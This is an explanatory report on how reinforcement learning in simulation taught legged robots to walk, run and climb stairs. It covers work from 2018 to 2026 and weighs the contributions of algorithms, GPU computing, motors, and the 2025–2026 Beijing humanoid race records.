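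Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so they are fairly easy to model. ANYmal's joints are harder to model because there are gears and a spring between each motor and its joint. An earlier model of these joints had nearly a hundred parameters, and Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a model based on equations without much success. They then moved the robot's feet in wave patterns for less than four minutes while pushing the robot by hand, and recorded over a million samples. They trained a small neural network on these samples to predict each joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from its target position, both now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. On data from walking, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed perfect motors.

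The team trained the walking policy in a simulator that included this network. When they trained with either alternative, the perfect motor or the hand-tuned equations, the physical robot fell before completing a single step. With the learned motor model, it ran at 1.5 metres per second, a quarter faster than its previous record. It also followed speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller, with an average error of 0.14 metres per second instead of 0.23.

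A separate policy let ANYmal get up after a fall, which none of the two-legged robots in Pomona had managed. The team placed the robot in nine awkward poses, one almost upside down, and by the second day of testing it righted itself from all nine. Planning such a movement with equations is hard because knees, feet and trunk can touch the floor in an unpredictable order.

Hwangbo and colleagues also used randomization, training on 30 versions of the robot whose masses differed by up to 15 percent. The policies kept working for more than three months while the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and replaced a joint drive with one whose spring was three times stiffer. Tuning the reward still took about two days for walking and a week for getting up, nearly all of it in simulation. The team ran all the tests on flat ground.

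Precise measurement is harder on a cheap robot. Yu and colleagues used the Darwin OP2, a small two-legged machine that costs less than $10,000 and whose motors can't measure their own torque accurately. They recorded it exercising its joints, standing and falling, and then fitted the simulator to several random subsets of the recordings. For training, they randomized the simulator's values within the spread of the fitted ones, widened by a tenth at each end. The policy also had three adjustable settings that changed how it walked. After training, the team searched for the settings that made the physical robot walk furthest, which took 25 trials and less than 15 minutes. The robot learned to walk forwards, backwards and sideways. The search has to be repeated when conditions change, so it doesn't suit a robot that steps from grass onto gravel.

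### A teacher that can see the ground

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues had ANYmal walk outdoors using proprioception alone. When they trained the policy directly by reinforcement learning on rough ground, it did not even learn to balance. It had to learn both to walk and to infer the shape of the ground from its joint readings, all from the same weak reward signal.

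They separated the two problems with teacher-student training. The teacher is a policy that learns by reinforcement learning with information only the simulator has, such as the height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. A robot in a forest has none of these, so the teacher never leaves the simulator. The student receives only the robot's own sensor readings, including the last two seconds of them, and learns to imitate the teacher by reducing

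(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's terrain summary − student's terrain summary)²

The teacher's network compresses its extra information into a short list of numbers, the terrain summary. Because the student controls the simulated robot during this stage, it also practises recovering from its own mistakes, with the teacher supplying the correct answer for each situation that arises.

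Imitation is possible because the sensor history contains clues about the ground. If a swinging foot stops early, it has probably hit something. ANYmal lifted its left front foot at most 12.9 centimetres on flat ground, but as high as 22.5 centimetres on the next swing after that foot struck a step. Engineers had written reflexes like this by hand for earlier controllers, but ANYmal's controller developed this one without any instruction.

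The curriculum automatically chose the terrain from simulated hills, steps and stairs. It favoured settings where the robot moved faster than 0.2 metres per second in the commanded direction between 50 and 90 percent of the time. The terrain became harder as the policy improved.

Removing each part of the method in turn showed how much it contributed. Without the teacher, the student couldn't walk on a slope or get over a step. Without the adaptive curriculum, success rates fell well below those of the full method. A student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5 percent less under a steady sideways push than one that received only the current reading.

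The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the physical robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second, against 0.20 for the laboratory's earlier model-based controller, which also failed often in the forest. With a 10-kilogram load that the team had never simulated, the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the older controller couldn't climb any. Two ANYmals also used the learned controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest, and completed four 60-minute missions without the controller failing. Robots of the same generation used the same controller everywhere, with no tuning for each site. A new terrain therefore needed none of the extra engineering that hand-written controllers had required, at least when it fell within what the policy could handle.

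The robot could only trot, and because it was blind, it moved cautiously and would have walked off a cliff if commanded to.

### Blind stairs and half-second adaptation

Four legs make recovery easier, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work on two. *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Siekmann, Green and colleagues, 2021) tested it on Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms. The team started from a training method for mostly flat ground and added randomized stairs, with steps 10 to 21 centimetres high and 24 to 30 centimetres deep. Each step also varied by up to a centimetre, so that the policy couldn't rely on regular stairs. The team first thought it also needed a more complicated reward, but after removing the additions to the reward one by one, it found that adding the stairs was enough.

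Policies trained only on flat ground could barely climb stairs in simulation, and networks without memory did poorly even after practising on stairs. On a real outdoor staircase, the policy with memory succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts going up and all 10 going down. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate going up is wide, from about 44 to 97 percent.

This robustness made the policies less efficient. In simulation on flat ground, the stair-trained policies used about 21 percent more energy per metre than the flat-ground ones, partly because they lifted their feet higher. When the team added a single input signalling whether stairs were within a metre, the policy regained most of the lost efficiency on flat ground, so some of the extra energy use came from not knowing what lay ahead.

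Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce that drawback by having the robot estimate its conditions as it walked. They trained the main policy with 17 numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings: the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local ground height. A small network compressed these to eight. Since the physical robot can't measure the 17 numbers, a second network learned to estimate the eight from the last half second of joint readings and commands. It can do this because a joint's response to a command depends on the conditions. Under a heavy load, for example, the leg falls further short of its target.

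The team compared this method with alternatives in simulation, using conditions slightly more extreme than those in training:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One policy for all conditions (plain randomization) | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% |
| Tuning the eight numbers by further trials | 41.7% |
| Same policy with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |
| Online adaptation (RMA) | 73.5% |
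| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |

Adaptation closed about four fifths of the performance gap between plain randomization and a policy that received the true conditions. Estimating the physical quantities directly did worse, perhaps because different combinations of them can have the same effect on the robot. The policy can adjust its movements without identifying whether a heavy load or a weak motor is the cause.

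The physical A1 robot often carried as much as 12 kilograms, its own weight. With adaptation switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, it rarely fell but did not move forward, the timid behaviour that too much variation in training tends to produce. With adaptation on, it had no failures on sand, mud or tall grass, crossed oily plastic with plastic-wrapped feet in 90 percent of runs, and came down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, and fewer where a method failed badly.

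Kumar and colleagues didn't build a detailed motor model, which Tan's and Hwangbo's teams had found essential. The A1's motors probably follow the simple torque rule more closely than ANYmal's spring-loaded joints do, though Kumar's team didn't test this explanation. Robots whose hardware is easier to describe may need less measurement.

### Adding sight without trusting it

A blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), ANYmal used laser scanners or depth cameras to build a map of ground heights as it walked. Such maps are often wrong. Snow can leave holes in them, tall grass looks like solid ground, and a shiny floor can look like a trench.

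The team therefore trained the student with corrupted maps, while the teacher received perfect heights. In 60 percent of training trials the student's map had ordinary noise, in 30 percent it had large offsets around each foot, and in 10 percent it was almost useless. The student's network learned to reconstruct the true ground from the noisy map and what the robot felt through its legs. It included a gate, a set of learned numbers that control how much of the map reaches the rest of the policy. When the robot stepped on a foam block that appeared solid, its estimate of the ground height dropped as soon as the foot sank. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest.

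The team compared the new controller with Lee and colleagues' blind one in ten trials at each step height. The blind controller began to fail often at 20 centimetres, while the sighted one was reliable up to 30.5. Top walking speed on flat ground doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second. The robot finished a 2.2-kilometre trail on the Etzel mountain in 78 minutes, close to the 76 that a hiking planner suggests for people. It didn't fall, though it stopped for a battery change and to have a shoe put back on.

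A policy can exploit a flaw in the simulator. The team first built its simulated stairs from a height map, which can't represent a vertical face, so the front of each step sloped slightly. The policy learned to use these slopes and then did poorly on real stairs. The team rebuilt the stairs from boxes, which have vertical faces. Randomizing the height and depth of the steps would not have solved the problem if every step still had a sloping front.

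### Humanoids, and what still fails in 2026

When a humanoid robot swings an arm or carries a box, its centre of mass shifts and its legs have to respond. Whole-body control means commanding the joints of the arms, trunk and legs together. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) describe domain randomization as a standard basis for training both four-legged and humanoid robots. They also review methods that go beyond it. One brings the simulator's physics closer to the real robot's so that a humanoid can learn agile whole-body movements. Another adjusts part of a humanoid's policy on the hardware while a robot arm keeps the humanoid safe. A third trains the policy on many computer-generated robot bodies so that it can adapt to new ones. The first two resemble Tan's and Yu's experiments, where researchers also needed data from the hardware to correct what the simulator had left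 out.

Reward design is still laborious because many hand-weighted terms have to express the task, the robot's limits and the preferred gait together. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) separated these jobs for a four-legged robot. The reward described only the task, explicit constraints enforced the motors' limits, and minimizing energy shaped the gait. Compared with a conventional reward, this cut the energy used per unit of distance by 56 percent and violations of the limits by 96 percent, with similar performance on rough terrain.

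Open stairs remain difficult. In 2021, Siekmann and colleagues found that slatted stairs often tripped Cassie in simulation even when they included them in training, because a blind robot relies on its foot meeting a solid face. *StairMaster* (2026) reports tests of Unitree's four-legged Go2 on hollow stairs, with 30 attempts on each staircase:

| Controller | 37-degree stairs | 55-degree stairs |
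|---|---|---|
| StairMaster | 93% | 63% |
| StairMaster without simulated depth-camera noise | 50% | 17% |
| The robot's built-in controller | 47% | 0% |
| Extreme Parkour and HIMLoco, two earlier methods | 0% | 0% |

Training on simulated camera images that were too clean lowered the success rate on the easier stairs by 43 percentage points, so the sim-to-real gap has partly moved from the motors to the sensors. Even the best controller failed on more than a third of its attempts at the steeper stairs.

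Other failures come from situations that training never included. Miki and colleagues noted that when the sensors can't detect a drop, their policy treats the ground as continuous, and the robot may step off. Their robot also couldn't free a leg from a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, because these movements differ too much from walking.

A change to the feet can spoil a working policy. Tsuruhara and colleagues put shoes on a Go2 robot whose policy had been trained without them. Commanded to walk backwards at 0.3 metres per second, it reached only about 0.1. The researchers froze the trained policy, which has about 190,000 adjustable numbers, and trained about 5,600 new ones around it. The adapted robot walked backwards at 0.25 metres per second. In simulation, 30,000 steps of practice, about ten minutes of walking, cut the average fall rate with curved soles, wooden sandals and skates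 from 55 percent to 6 percent. Randomizing over shoes in the original training would have required guessing their shapes, weights and grip in advance, and would probably have made the robot more cautious.

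## What did faster simulators, cheaper computing and better hardware each contribute?

The team training ANYmal found that its simulated stairs had sloping fronts, so it had to rebuild the stairs and retrain the policy. Most fixes of this kind require a new training run, so the length of a run limits how many mistakes a team can find and correct in a year. Between 2018 and 2025, the time needed to train a walking policy fell from hours or days to minutes. Electric motors became tougher and cheaper over roughly the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

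### Why learning to walk takes so much practice

The random error in a policy-gradient update shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trials, so halving it takes four times as much practice. Training needs hundreds or thousands of these updates, and the algorithms that most locomotion teams use discard their data after each one because it describes how an older policy behaved. Domain randomization further increases the amount of practice needed.

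*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) reports training a simulated two-legged walker for 1,000 updates, each using 50,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. The walker therefore practised for 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days, but the computation took only about two hours on a 16-core machine. The researchers thought a physical robot could plausibly practise for 5.8 days if someone found a way to reset it and keep it from damaging itself. Kumar and colleagues' A1 policy needed 139 days of simulated practice, which would be much harder to do on a physical robot because someone would have to pick it up when it fell.

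A processor core usually simulates one robot at a time, so researchers used more cores to train faster. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier runs in which a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 21 minutes with 48 cores, 10 minutes with 1,440, and 3.7 minutes with more than 8,000. The last run used about 170 times as many cores as the first but was only about six times as fast, though the algorithms also differed.

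A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once. This suits the simulation of many identical robots, because they all obey the same equations and differ only in their positions, speeds and forces. Liang and colleagues put all their humanoids into one simulated scene on one GPU. Starting a calculation on the GPU takes the same time however many robots are involved, so extra robots added little time until total output levelled off at about 60,000 simulation steps per second with 750 humanoids. Each step covered 1/120 of a second, so the GPU produced about 500 seconds of simulated movement every second. With one GPU and one processor core, a humanoid learned to run in under 20 minutes, though only in simulation.

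### Four thousand robots on one GPU

Simulating physics took up only part of the training time. Normally the computer's central processor simulated the robots and a GPU updated the neural network that controlled them, so data had to move between the two chips. Hwangbo and colleagues' simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer. At that speed, it should have simulated nine days of walking in about 13 minutes, but training took four hours. Most of that time must have gone to running the network, updating it and handling the data.

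Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved all of these jobs onto one GPU, using Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator. They trained ANYmal to follow speed commands over slopes, rough ground, obstacles and stairs, with 108 measurements of the surrounding ground height among the policy's inputs. On a single workstation GPU, an RTX A6000, training took under four minutes for flat ground and under twenty for uneven ground. The settings for the uneven-ground run show how much walking that was:

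4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates = 147,456,000 steps

147,456,000 steps × 0.02 seconds = 2,949,120 seconds ≈ 34 days

The GPU therefore simulated and trained on more than 2,400 seconds of walking every second. Each virtual robot practised for only 12 minutes, so the speed came from the number of robots, not from simulating each one especially fast. At the same rate, the four-minute run would include about 7 days of walking, and probably more, because flat ground is quicker to simulate.

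The simulator couldn't easily change the ground during training, so the team laid out every terrain as tiles on one large map, arranged in levels of increasing difficulty. A robot moved up a level, to higher steps or steeper slopes, if it walked off its tile, and moved down if it covered less than half the distance its command required. After 500 updates the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and after 1,000 the robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain.

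The team also varied the number of robots and the batch size, which is the total number of steps that all the robots take between updates. They ran 128 to 16,384 robots with batches of about 49,000, 98,000 and 197,000 steps, always for 1,500 updates. Larger batches produced better policies but took longer to train. A reference policy trained with 20,000 robots and a batch of one million steps performed best but took much longer.

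With the batch fixed, adding robots leaves fewer steps for each one. In a batch of 98,304 steps, each of 128 robots walks for 15 seconds, but each of 16,384 robots moves for only 0.12 seconds. Rewards dropped sharply with the most robots, because the algorithm needs about half a second of continuous movement to work out which actions led to rewards. Policies trained with very few robots were also somewhat worse, because successive moments of one robot's walk are much alike and the batch contained less variety. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of 100,000 to 200,000 steps. Up to a point, running more robots in parallel therefore improved the policy as well as the speed.

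In simulation the policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The physical ANYmal also walked up and down stairs, but errors in its map of the ground made it less robust, and the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second. Rudin and colleagues were trying to train quickly and said other techniques would give a more robust policy.

### The computing behind a walking policy

The table compares training runs from 2018 to 2025. The times for the 2020 and 2022 policies come from Rudin and colleagues, and the practice time for Minitaur follows from Tan and colleagues' limit of 7 million steps of 6 milliseconds each.

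| Year | What the policy learned | Hardware | Training time | Simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Minitaur galloping on a flat floor | 25 simulations in parallel | 3.25 hours | 12 hours |
| 2019 | ANYmal walking on a flat floor | one desktop PC | 4 hours | 9 days |
| 2019 | ANYmal getting up after a fall | one desktop PC | 11 hours | 79 days |
| 2020 | ANYmal crossing rough ground blind | – | 12 hours | – |
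| 2021 | ANYmal crossing rough ground with a height map | one RTX A6000 GPU | under 20 minutes | 34 days |
| 2022 | ANYmal hiking with unreliable maps | – | 120 hours | – |
| 2025 | Humanoids walking on rough ground while being pushed | one RTX 4090 GPU | 15 minutes | – |

Practice became much faster to compute, but the amount of it did not shrink. One second of computing produced about 4 seconds of practice for Minitaur, 54 for ANYmal's flat-ground walk in 2019, and more than 2,400 in 2021. The 2021 run was 36 times shorter than the blind policy's and 360 times shorter than the hiking policy's, but those ratios overstate the improvement, because the longer runs trained policies that coped with mud, snow and faulty sensors.

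Training took longer again for a while with humanoids, because they have more joints and need strong randomization to stay upright. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) shortened training for two commercial humanoids, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1. Their algorithms store old data and learn from it repeatedly, which helps most when the physics is slow to compute. Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual choice, learned more slowly and struggled when the robot was pushed every one to three seconds. They also used fewer than ten reward terms, while earlier humanoid work often used more than twenty. Teaching the G1 to imitate human dancing took more computing power, with four data-centre GPUs and 16,384 simulated robots.

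Seo and colleagues explain that short training runs matter because a team trains a policy, tests it on the robot, corrects whatever the simulator got wrong and then trains again. Twenty runs of 120 hours each would take 100 days of computing, while twenty runs of 20 minutes each would take less than seven hours.

### Could a laboratory have afforded this in 2005, 2010 or 2015?

One way to answer is to work backwards from the price of computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, a study by a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The computing speed that a dollar bought doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs typical of machine-learning research. If n is the number of years before 2021, a GPU of the same price would have needed

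20 minutes × 2^(n/2.5)

For 2010, n is 11 and the multiplier is about 21, so the run would have taken 7 hours. With the faster doubling time, the multiplier is about 40 and the run would have taken 13 hours.

The other way is to look at walkers that people trained at the time. In 2010 Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann, in *Optimizing Walking Controllers for Uncertain Inputs and Environments*, taught a simulated human to walk while random forces pushed it. In each round they tried 19 versions of the controller, ten times each, for ten seconds at a time, and they needed a few hundred rounds. With 300 rounds, the simulated human walked for

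19 × 10 × 10 seconds × 300 = 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

This usually took one night on 20 processors, so 34 days of walking would have taken about five nights. The 2015 walker practised for 5.8 days in two hours, and at that speed 34 days would have taken about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the time for 2005 is four times the 2010 figure.

| Year | On a GPU of the same price as in 2021 | On ordinary processors |
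|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 28 to 71 hours | about 21 nights on 20 processors |
| 2010 | 7 to 13 hours | about 5 nights on 20 processors |
| 2015 | 1.8 to 2.5 hours | about 12 hours on 16 cores |

The GPU column is hypothetical. As late as 2018, Liang and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied GPU physics to robotics. GPU memory also grew more slowly than GPU speed, and the 2021 run needed about 6 gigabytes. The processor column mixes different simulators. Wang and colleagues computed 2,400 physics steps for each second of walking, while Rudin and colleagues computed 200. Either column could easily be several times too high or too low.

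Even so, a well-equipped laboratory could have done one such run in 2010, and perhaps in 2005. Five nights is no longer than the 120 hours that ANYmal's hiking policy took to train. A whole research project would have been much harder. Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers for each condition they compared. At five nights each, 100 controllers would have taken the 2010 cluster more than a year, whereas at 20 minutes each they take 33 hours.

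The central idea of domain randomization was also available in 2010. Wang and colleagues' walker could withstand a push of 125 newtons in one direction after training without pushes, and 425 newtons after training with 400-newton pushes. But their work was for computer animation, and their controller had a hand-designed structure with adjustable settings. Ha and colleagues describe robots that learned in a similar way, including a humanoid that had walked by 2009, and say that such simple policies limited what the robots could learn. Training large neural networks dependably became practical only with Trust Region Policy Optimization in 2015 and Proximal Policy Optimization in 2017. So in 2010 the lack of a good learning algorithm was probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

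### Motors that survive a bad step

A robot's leg has to push hard while its joints turn fairly slowly, but small electric motors work best spinning fast with little torque. Engineers traditionally solved this with a high-ratio gearbox. A gear ratio of G multiplies the motor's torque by G, but it multiplies the inertia the rotor adds at the joint by G². At a ratio of 100 to 1 that inertia is 10,000 times the rotor's own, compared with 36 times at 6 to 1. If a foot hits the ground early, the leg stops at once while the rotor's momentum keeps driving it, and the gear teeth take the shock. Friction in such a gearbox also prevents an outside push from turning the motor, so the motor's current no longer shows how hard the leg is pushing.

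Engineers had several ways around this, but Ha and colleagues describe a drawback to each. Hydraulic joints, as in BigDog and the 2015 Atlas, are powerful for their weight but expensive, and need specialist maintenance. Springs after the gearbox, as in ANYmal, soften the impact but limit how quickly the joint can change its force. Torque sensors measure the force directly, but a hard landing can damage them.

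Sangbae Kim, a mechanical engineer at MIT, took another route with a series of four-legged robots called Cheetah. Kim's team combined motors that produce high torque for their weight with a low gear ratio. To produce the same torque at the joint, a motor geared at 6 to 1 needs about 17 times as much torque as one geared at 100 to 1. But with low gearing, a knock on the foot turns the motor instead of breaking the gears, and the motor's current gives a good measure of the force. This makes the joint compliant, meaning that it yields when pushed, and the software can set how much. Ha and colleagues cite work on these motors from 2014 and say the design has since become dominant in legged robots.

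In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Kim said people had tried reinforcement learning before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when a policy goes wrong. Kim thinks reinforcement learning solved much of two-legged walking, but "the hardware was the enabler."

Kim designed the motors, so other robots are a useful check on the claim that they were necessary. Training in simulation already meant that most falls no longer happened on the physical robot, and ANYmal, whose joints use gears and springs, learned to walk and to get up. Some kind of compliance seems to have been necessary, but Kim's version wasn't the only one that worked. Low-gear motors are also easier to simulate than ANYmal's spring-loaded joints.

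Hwangbo and colleagues best separated the effects of software and hardware, because they ran old and new controllers on the same robot, ANYmal. Learning raised its top speed only to 1.5 metres per second, though learned walking also needed 23 to 36 percent less torque than the older gaits. Better hardware made a far larger difference to speed. They note that the MIT Cheetah had already run at over 5 metres per second, and that Boston Dynamics' WildCat had reportedly reached 8.5, both with engineered controllers. Learning helped more where ANYmal's older controllers were weak, such as in recovering from falls and crossing soft ground.

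*Pretraining quadrupeds*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the ANYmal robot's hardware probably improved between papers in ways that made learning easier. The Zurich laboratory behind the papers also helps to develop the robot. The essay presents its argument as a theory that only insiders could confirm.

### Cheaper robots and shared code

Low-gear motors became cheaper and easier to obtain over the following decade, according to Quanta Magazine. Ha and colleagues write that free robot designs from universities and inexpensive machines from companies dramatically sped up experiments. They list Unitree's A1, Go1 and Go2 among the most popular robots for demonstrating learned walking, because of their price and performance. The robot Cassie ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021. Jonathan Hurst, who helped create it, told Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster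 than a human* (2026) that teams around the world now reproduce the approach behind that run at a fraction of the cost. These accounts are good evidence that prices fell, but not of how much they fell.

Free software spread in the same period. Tan and colleagues released their simulated Minitaur in 2018, Rudin and colleagues published their training code in 2021, and Seo and colleagues published theirs in 2025. A newcomer could then start from a system that already worked. Rudin and colleagues' tests suggest that their system could be adapted to different robots with few changes. They retrained ANYmal with an arm that added about 20 percent to its weight, and changed nothing else. The A1 needed new motor settings, and the two-legged Cassie needed one extra reward for standing on a single foot. These robots were simulated, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the policies would have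 worked on the real machines.

### What changed for the 2026 racers

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors were already good enough for robots to run short distances, but that cooling was the bottleneck over long ones. Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so 1.5 times the torque produces 2.25 times as much heat. The phone company Honor, which built the robot that won the April 2026 half-marathon, cooled the robot's motors with a liquid circulation system adapted from its smartphones.

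Its legs also suited running. Ding pointed out that the fastest robots had huge motors at the hips and knees, but light shins and feet, and small arms. The effort of swinging a weight grows with the square of its distance from the hip, so a kilogram 80 centimetres down the leg is 64 times as hard to swing as one 10 centimetres down. Light lower legs also waste less energy each time a foot strikes the ground.

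Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who helped to build Cassie, sees no scientific advance in how the robots run. He credits the improvement since the previous year's race to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment." The previous year's robots were slower and many broke, and the number of teams rose from about 20 to more than 100 in a year. Cassie had run outdoors with a learned controller five years earlier, which supports his view. But his view is partly inference where it concerns software, because Scientific American describes training in simulation only as the likely basis for robots like Honor's. His explanation also covers only one year of progress and would not fit the years from 2015 to 2021, when the training method itself was new.

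### Which ingredients were necessary?

Dates in the table mark the first convincing demonstration or release. "Necessary" means that learned walking on physical robots would probably not have reached the stated level without the ingredient or a close substitute.

| Date | Ingredient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Training a simulated human against random pushes | Necessary in some form for walking outdoors |
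| 2012 | MuJoCo, a fast general simulator with rigid contact | Necessary, or one like it, for training in simulation |
| 2014 | Low-gear, compliant electric motors | Made robots tougher and easier to simulate; springs could substitute |
| 2015–2017 | Dependable algorithms for training neural-network policies | Probably necessary |
| 2018 | Robot physics on a GPU | Sped up training |
| 2018–2019 | Accurate models of a robot's own motors | Necessary for some robots |
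| 2020 | Teacher-student training | Necessary for ANYmal to cross rough ground blind |
| 2021 | Thousands of robots on one GPU, with free code | Sped up research |
| About 2021 | Inexpensive four-legged robots | Sped up research |
| 2025 | Humanoid training in 15 minutes | Sped up research |
| 2026 | Liquid-cooled motors in a record-breaking racer | Probably necessary for long, fast runs; not for walking |

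The entries marked as speeding things up are the most reliable, because one robot that managed without an ingredient is enough to show that it wasn't necessary. ANYmal ran in 2019 after training on a desktop PC, so the first learned running did not depend on simulating thousands of robots on a GPU. The simplest walking did not require simulation at all. Interconnects describes a 2022 experiment in which a four-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes in the real world, after researchers had restricted it to fairly safe movements.

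The evidence that an ingredient was necessary is weaker. It comes mostly from one team removing the ingredient and finding that its own robot failed. Another team may manage without it, as Kumar and colleagues did without a detailed motor model. For the learning algorithms, the evidence is mainly that earlier, simpler policies achieved much less, but computers and simulators improved during the same years and may explain part of the difference.

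Fast training can also be necessary. Rudin and colleagues used their fast runs to reduce the training set-up to its essential parts, and Seo and colleagues found that adding simulated robots helped most on the difficult task of imitating human movement. A team that waits five days for each attempt may never develop a skill that takes hundreds of attempts to get right. Whole-body humanoid control may be such a skill, though nobody can be sure without knowing how far slower methods would have gone.

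Each factor's contribution is least certain for the 2026 racers, because cheaper motors, better cooling, shared code and more money all arrived within a few years of one another. Testing a 2021 controller on a 2026 body would help separate their effects, much as Hwangbo and colleagues did by running old and new controllers on the same ANYmal robot.

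## How good are legged robots in 2026, and was the improvement sudden?

Race results don't show how much of an improvement came from software and how much from hardware, but they do provide dates, distances and times. Beijing has held two annual contests for humanoids since 2025, a half-marathon in April and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. The winning robots became two to three times faster between the first and second editions of each. It is far harder to tell how much less often they fell.

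### The record from 2021 to 2026

In July 2021, Cassie ran 5 kilometres outdoors in just over 53 minutes, including several minutes its handlers spent restarting it after two falls. Hurst told Scientific American that he believes no two-legged robot had run outdoors with a learned controller before. The following May, Cassie set a Guinness record by running 100 metres in 24.73 seconds, starting and finishing in a standing pose.

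Only 6 of the 21 robots finished the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, and many fell, spun out of control or had their heads fall off, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) gives its top speed as 12 kilometres per hour, so the race would have taken it at least an hour and three quarters even without its three battery changes.

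A year later Honor's robot, Lightning, ran the half-marathon in 50:26. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 the month before.

The sprint record fell several times within five days that August. On 22 August a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). The best time was 8.86 by the 25th, and the winner of the final on the 26th ran 8.64 (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close*, 2026). Another robot, Honor's Lightning, ran 8.94 (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026). All four finalists in the 400 metres beat the human record of 43.03 seconds, with times from 38.15 to 40.08 (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026). Robots also beat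 the human records in the 1,500 metres and the high jump (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*). Most of these sources are Chinese state media, but the Associated Press also reported the 8.86.

| Date | Robot | Event | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Cassie | 5 km | about 53 min | 1.6 m/s |
| May 2022 | Cassie | 100 m | 24.73 s | 4.0 m/s |
| November 2024 | RAIBO2 (four legs) | marathon | 4:19:52 | 2.7 m/s |
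| April 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| August 2025 | Unitree H1 | 400 m | 88 s | 4.5 m/s |
| April 2026 | Honor Lightning | half-marathon | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 400 m | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s |
| August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

The four-legged RAIBO2, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), holds an endurance record. It ran a marathon in South Korea on a single battery charge. Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025), in *RAIBO2*, report that it used 1,280 watt-hours over a course with 286 metres of climbing, and calculate that it could run 67 kilometres with a larger battery. They put the limit for earlier legged robots at about 20 kilometres. RAIBO2 used 0.25 joules per metre travelled for each newton of its weight, while a human runner uses about 0.37. At 3 metres per second, two thirds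 of its power turned into heat in the motors and their electronics.

### Under what conditions?

In the 2026 half-marathon, the robots ran on a dedicated course they had rehearsed, with support crews following them and humans running in separate lanes. Robots could race with or without a human pilot, and the organisers multiplied the piloted robots' times by 1.2 for the ranking, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, a June 2026 article in the magazine China Today. A piloted robot finished first in 48:19, but the penalty raised its time to 57:59, so the title went to Lightning, which steered itself. Even for autonomous robots, the rules allowed people to step in under four kinds of circumstances. Crews could change a battery in under ten seconds without restarting the robot.

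During its 50:26 run, Lightning itself crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again.

Organisers said 38 percent of the entries ran autonomously. According to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, 18 of the 47 teams that finished were autonomous, also 38 percent, and 29 were piloted. If the organisers' figure covers all entries, autonomous robots finished about as often as piloted ones. Steering on a known route therefore doesn't seem to have stopped most of the robots that failed to finish.

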